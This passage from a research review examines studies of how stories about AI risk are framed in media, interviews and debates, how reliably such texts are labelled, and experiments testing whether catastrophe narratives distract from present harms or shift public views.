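The labels are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The models treated LeCun's claim that superintelligence will arrive gradually as incompatible with Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but both could be true. The other two root clashes depend on whether people would get a second chance after an AI catastrophe, yet the models labelled one causal and the other factual. If such choices are common, the table's figures are much less precise than their decimal places imply.

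Values are also easy to miss. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether to accept a 1% chance of it in return for a cure for cancer. The speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unsaid, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts, even though its participants had two months to bring up their values. This is some support for their finding, but the institute had asked the participants for forecasts, so it isn't surprising that they disagreed about them.

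The last part of the study comes closer to a story than a list of premises does, because the models grouped arguments that relied on the same sequence of causes. One of the most common sequences among pessimists, found in 14 arguments from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. The first of these is the loss-of-control storyline, and the other two are replies to it.

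However, the analysis leaves out most of the characters, so a speaker who blames greedy executives for the misaligned superintelligence could be grouped with one who blames nobody. One host also chose the guests. The results describe prominent speakers, most of whom know a good deal about technology, and can't show why members of the public disagree.

### Newspapers, tweets and 57 interviews

Anthis and colleagues combined interviews with an analysis of 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. From each article they used only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot" or "machine learning", 84 words on average. This removed any plot that ran through a whole article. They also analysed complete articles and got similar results, though with fewer topics specific to AI.

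They call the resulting clusters of words "atomic frames" and acknowledge that these are only building blocks. An entrepreneur might combine the cluster about computer chips with the one about a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with the one about fear. To find out how people combine the clusters, the researchers used them as prompts in interviews with people who work in AI. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, recruiting participants through LinkedIn.

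They identified three debates:

- **Method.** Some people want experts to build rules and knowledge into AI, while others want it to learn for itself from enormous amounts of data and computing power. Supporters of the second approach associate it with rapid progress, and its opponents with bias and possibly existential risk. Eoin, an entrepreneur, complained that people wanted to "buy a bigger box" instead of understanding the problem.
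- **Mind.** AI is either a tool or something more like a coworker. Sergio, a software engineer, called the coworker idea "a marketing ploy", while a participant called Raymond thought one system deserved the status of "an early proto-entity".
- **Morality.** Some wanted to slow AI down and others to speed it up. Participants tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks, but not both. Sergio said that he stopped listening when he heard words like "catastrophic".

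The second debate resembles Field's division between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Anthis and colleagues found it by a different method, which makes the division more believable.

The interviews also contain complete stories that clusters of words could not reveal. Deepak, a data scientist in India, described how the British had bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back, destroying India's textile industry within a few decades. He feared that a few companies or countries could now use AI to manipulate the whole world. His account is close to "The rich get richer", with a villain, victims and a sequence of events. But Deepak took it from his country's history, so it could be as much a lesson from experience as a familiar plot. A topic model would probably have put his words under trade or India.

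Between 2021 and 2023, participants became more worried about the pace of change. Marco, a manager who worked on AI policy, said in 2023 that he had "difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". People in senior jobs worried that their skills were becoming outdated, while younger participants were more often excited. The debate about mind also became more personal as people used the new chatbots. In 2021 Roberto, a researcher, spoke in general terms about people trying to recreate something similar to themselves. Two years later, Diana, a data scientist, said of her own experience, "It blows my mind. It scares me."

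It is hard to say how large these changes were because only 13 people took part in both rounds, so some of the difference may come from who was interviewed. The researchers also chart how often 36 of the Twitter clusters came up over time, but they base their claims about change on the interviews.

Their most interesting suggestion is that a warning can lose its recommendation as it spreads. Investors who hear that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate the industry may remember only the first part, and invest in the industry. They cite Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's remark is unusually direct testimony that a warning about AI affected what somebody did, though it is only one man's account and the effect was the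 opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

### Checking the labels

All these results depend on labels, and the usual way to check a label is to have two people apply it separately. Simple agreement can mislead, because two coders who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

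Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each tells the loss-of-control storyline.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 40 | 10 |
| **First coder: no** | 10 | 40 |

Two coders agree on 80 of 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder says yes half the time. By chance, both would say yes to a quarter of the passages and no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The coders achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

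The correction matters most for rare stories. If each coder instead finds the storyline in only five of the 100 passages, and they never pick the same ones, they still agree on the 90 passages that neither picked. But chance agreement is now 0.905, slightly above their actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa is slightly below zero. Passages about AI catastrophe are rare in most collections of news, so coders can reach a high percentage of agreement without agreeing on which passages are about it.

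Fast and Horvitz reported percentage agreement, not kappa. Their workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. If 70% is the rate at which any two workers agreed, and optimistic labels were two or three times as common as pessimistic ones, kappa would be only about 0.2 to 0.3, which is a weak basis for fine distinctions of mood.

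They also tested how many of the three workers should have to mark a concern before it counted, but only for military uses of AI. When one vote was enough, 81% of the labelled paragraphs actually expressed the concern. Requiring two votes made every label correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They chose one vote for all the hopes and concerns because many were rare. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about a fifth of those 231 mentions were mistakes.

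The two readers in Ryazanov and colleagues' study agreed on more than 75% of the sentences. The percentages each reader gave imply a kappa of at least about 0.44 for whether AI was the source of danger. That is only moderate agreement, but both readers found an increase of about 30 percentage points or more, which is too large for their disagreements to explain. A more serious worry is that both readers may have expected an increase and judged the sentences accordingly, since a sentence that mentions ChatGPT by name almost certainly comes from the later period.

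Koçak and colleagues asked two doctoral students to extract the arguments from 30 of the summaries and then judge those the models had extracted. In the first test, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and both reported that the models had missed some. After the researchers revised the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. This is encouraging, but the second test used the same 30 summaries, and the students knew they were judging a new version. Accepting a reasonable answer is also easier than reaching it independently.

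The students' test covered only the extraction of arguments. The main finding depends on the clashes between premises, for which the researchers report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both worker models found 74% of the clashes in the final list. When they found the same clash, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

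Anthis coded all the interviews alone. He and his colleagues defend this as common practice in sociology and warn that requiring agreement between coders can impose the wrong standards on interpretive research. Their defence is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a debate exists, since one clear example is enough. It is less convincing for their claim about which view was most common among participants, because another coder might count differently.

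*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), which is about using language models to study news coverage, and *The Many Morals of AI* both cite research on "large language model hacking", the hidden risks of letting a model label text. A researcher who tries five models and ten sets of instructions has fifty possible results, and may choose the most interesting one without meaning to cheat. She can guard against this by fixing the model and the instructions in advance, then testing them on passages that people have already labelled and that were not used to write the instructions. For stories about AI risk, she should report kappa separately for the villain, the cause and the remedy, because coders who agree that a passage is about catastrophe may still disagree about who caused it.

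## Experiments on whether stories about AI risk change minds

Researchers can't tell from labeling the news, however carefully, whether reading it changed anyone's mind. People choose what they read, and those who already worry about AI are more likely to pick up a book about an AI disaster. Its readers will therefore be more worried than other people even if the book has no effect.

Suppose the readers rate their worry at 7 out of 10 and everyone else averages 4. That gap of 3 points has two parts:

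$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of the book} + \text{gap that existed anyway}$$

If the readers would have scored 6 without the book, it added only 1 point. Nobody can observe that 6, because the same person can't both read the book and not read it. Researchers instead compare randomly assigned groups. When a coin toss decides who reads the book, the two groups should start out about equally worried, and similar in age, education and interest in science fiction. In a large sample, any later difference between them then comes from the reading.

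Most of these experiments take minutes, so they can test only whether one more story changes the minds of people who have already heard many. A null result could mean that stories have no effect, or that earlier stories had already changed people's views. Any change the experiments do find may be gone a week later.

### The claim that catastrophe distracts

One of the more directly tested claims about AI stories is that attention to catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI is already causing. The best argument for it is that ministers' time, newspapers' front pages and research councils' budgets are all limited. Extinction is more dramatic than a computer wrongly stopping someone's benefits, so it may take a larger share of all three than the evidence for it deserves. People who lose their benefits this way usually can't win that attention back.

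One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues said that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who have both written books about advanced AI, tell "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The same article gives a version of this complaint from the global South, that rich countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

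*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each of them. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, that investment wouldn't necessarily have caused anyone to neglect present harms. It is more plausible, according to the article, that technology executives distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but talk of existential risk may not be what made them prominent.

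### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. These topics correspond roughly to the loss-of-control, present-harm and acceleration storylines. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

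Participants then rated various outcomes. The first experiment used only a "capability" rating, which meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed likelihood with impact, so after the first experiment they added separate ratings for "likelihood", the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it did.

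If the distraction claim is right, people who read about existential risk should rate immediate risks lower. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
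| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few P values would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values account for this.

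The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate risks is negative, but that fall of 0.42 is hard to dismiss because it is the largest effect in the table on the ten-point scale and only just misses the threshold. The third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of that size unlikely among the Americans who took part. Its measure was also steadier because each participant rated every statement rather than one picked at random. However, half of the second sample was British, so a difference between the countries could also explain the conflict.

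This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because someone who rates risks one at a time can give all of them a 10, and the distraction claim is about what people neglect when they can't attend to everything. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes in the earlier experiments, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

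The experiments also provide little evidence on whether stories work differently from other kinds of text. Five headlines contain at most fragments of a plot, and the comparison group read nothing, rather than a plain text with the same facts.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Its writer objected that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, but inferred that any bias she had ran against her own finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

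### Policymakers, funders and the media

Critics can accept all these results and still believe that stories about AI risk distract from documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. If a government hired twenty specialists in AI catastrophe and none in welfare algorithms, voters might still be just as worried about welfare algorithms, and a survey of voters would not detect the change in government.

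The reply is fair, but it changes the claim to one for which critics need their own evidence. They would need to show, for example, that grants for bias research shrank as grants for extinction research grew, and that the money would otherwise have gone to bias research.

An older experiment studied policymakers' attention directly. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The researchers also varied whether an email emphasised technological competition or ethics. According to the summary that The Living Library reprinted, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested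 because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff then counted which offices clicked on the links and which registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story and 28% higher among those that received expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

Almost anything might have drawn more engagement than a dull description of a think tank. Comparing the story with the expert information is more informative, and there the story had no clear advantage. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. The experiment is dated too, because it came out in July 2023 and legislators have heard a great deal about AI since then. A single email might now interest them less, as engagement was higher in states with less previous experience of AI.

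The two themes worked equally well, so legislators were as willing to read about ethics as about economic rivalry. Neither theme was extinction, so the experiment didn't test whether stories about extinction distract from AI's present harms. A small change would test this. Researchers could send half the offices a story about runaway AI, then offer every office a fact sheet on facial recognition a week later. If the offices that received the story opened the fact sheet less often, that would support the critics' claim of distraction.

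Researchers can also run experiments on the media. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, which published articles on agreed subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 extra posts about the broad policy areas the articles covered, equal to about 63% of a normal day's discussion. The study wasn't about AI, but a similar experiment could have outlets publish articles about AI catastrophe in randomly chosen weeks and test whether people post less about biased algorithms in those weeks. It couldn't measure effects on budgets, which change too slowly and for too many reasons.

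### A talk at Harvard

A book talk gives people far more of a story than five headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised its argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly using counterarguments collected beforehand. The audience asked questions afterwards. Kestin suggested, among other things, that language models might be better placed to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

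*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a median based on ranges can only move in jumps. The average rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

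The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups began with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move more just because they had started lower. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better equipped to follow the counterarguments, but the figure for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk. People whom Soares had just alarmed might well decide that they had known very little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

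Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could rise only slightly, and it reached 96% afterwards. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. People who choose to attend a talk about this book aren't typical even of Harvard, and what persuaded them might have annoyed a less sympathetic audience.

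There was also no control group. World events probably didn't change anyone's mind within an hour, so the before-and-after comparison is more convincing than it would be over a year. But participants knew what answers the speaker hoped for, and anonymity removes only some of the pressure to give them. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching answer to the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, their absence would have raised the average. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could hold, the organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and surveyed those who missed out as a control group.

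Participants also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who raised them. Kestin and Soares think this fits with people updating their beliefs, but it fits equally well with people picking up a fluent speaker's confidence. Soares argued for the conclusion on stage and also co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin describe most of these weaknesses themselves.

### Longer readings and vivid scenarios

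Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages to read and tested whether they had understood them. One packet, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterward, the 97 people who read it and passed the test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is central to the storyline.

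The researchers assigned the packets at random but judged the effect of this one by comparing its readers' answers before and after, as in the Harvard study. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so the gloomier answers in the second survey may be due to the change in questions. The question about society doesn't have this problem, and the evidence that answers to it changed is extremely strong.

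For the main experiment, with the other 718 participants, Hou and colleagues tested a smaller change by writing two versions of the same neutral articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Field's survey of experts suggests that it matters a great deal whether someone sees AI as an agent or a tool, but changing a few verbs evidently isn't enough to shift a reader between those views. The researchers note that repeated exposure over a long period could still have an effect.

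Field included a passage from *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his small test because of its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. It had no clearer effect than the other passages. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold their worldviews firmly, though his test was too small to show whether he is right.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known recent AI risk scenario, a detailed story of AI that speeds up its own development. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that it wins over the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They suggest that readers with no feeling for exponential growth will dismiss the scenario as unrealistic.

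Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages rather than the scenario itself. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs ranked first among the themes, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, though it did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24. One of the lowest-ranked messages was a very short story about mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

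Unlike the headline experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages. But it measures which message they prefer, not how each one affects them, so a message can rank last out of six themes and still change minds. The researchers, who work for organisations that want the public to demand rules for AI, conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If they are right that extinction interests people so little, talking about it is also unlikely to distract the public much from other issues.

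None of this evidence shows how long a change lasts. Field says he didn't follow up with his participants, Hou and colleagues tested a single session, and the Harvard audience answered the second survey the same evening. A survey a month later would be cheap and more useful than another measurement taken right after the reading.

### From worry to policy and action

A story can make people more worried without changing what they want governments to do. The clearest recent demonstration concerns cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites rather than AI risk. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story about the problem happening to them. In one story about science funding, for example, the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because the government cut grants for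 training doctors. The researchers randomly assigned other people to read an expert-written story on the same broad topic, or to use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

The effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A rise of half a standard deviation would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile.

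| Compared with | Felt closeness, science | Felt closeness, satellites | Policy support, science | Policy support, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Writing about something irrelevant | +0.80 | +0.90 | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The personal stories made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for action rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is more polarising. After the first experiment, they had also replaced their two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, so better measurement may partly explain the difference. In both experiments, the effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject, which fits the Harvard results and the legislators' clicks.

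AI risk could resemble either case. Many people still know little about it, as with satellites, but politicians now argue about it in public. Either way, a campaigner who shows that a story frightened people hasn't yet shown that they will support a new law.

Two climate experiments also measured behaviour and got opposite results. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual report on climate change or one of two AI-written messages from the future. The messages were not detectably better than the report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate. Most of the AI experiments lack this comparison between a story and a plain text.

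*The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with about 6,000 people. Some participants watched a short fictional film about climate campaigners, which served as a loose backstory to a real American climate law. Participants' belief that the government responds to citizens rose by only 0.07 standard deviations with facts about the law alone, but by 0.5 with the film. The film also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and the number of people looking for information about climate marches by about half.

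Film may work better than text, but the plots also differed. The letters came from people who would have to live with the climate, while the film showed people who did something about it. Plots in which people act seem to be less common in stories about AI, and they may matter more there because most of the British respondents in *Scary Robots* felt powerless over how AI develops. Researchers could test this by giving one group a story in which AI escapes and everyone dies, giving another group a version in which campaigners get a law passed in time, and counting how many people in each group write to their representatives.
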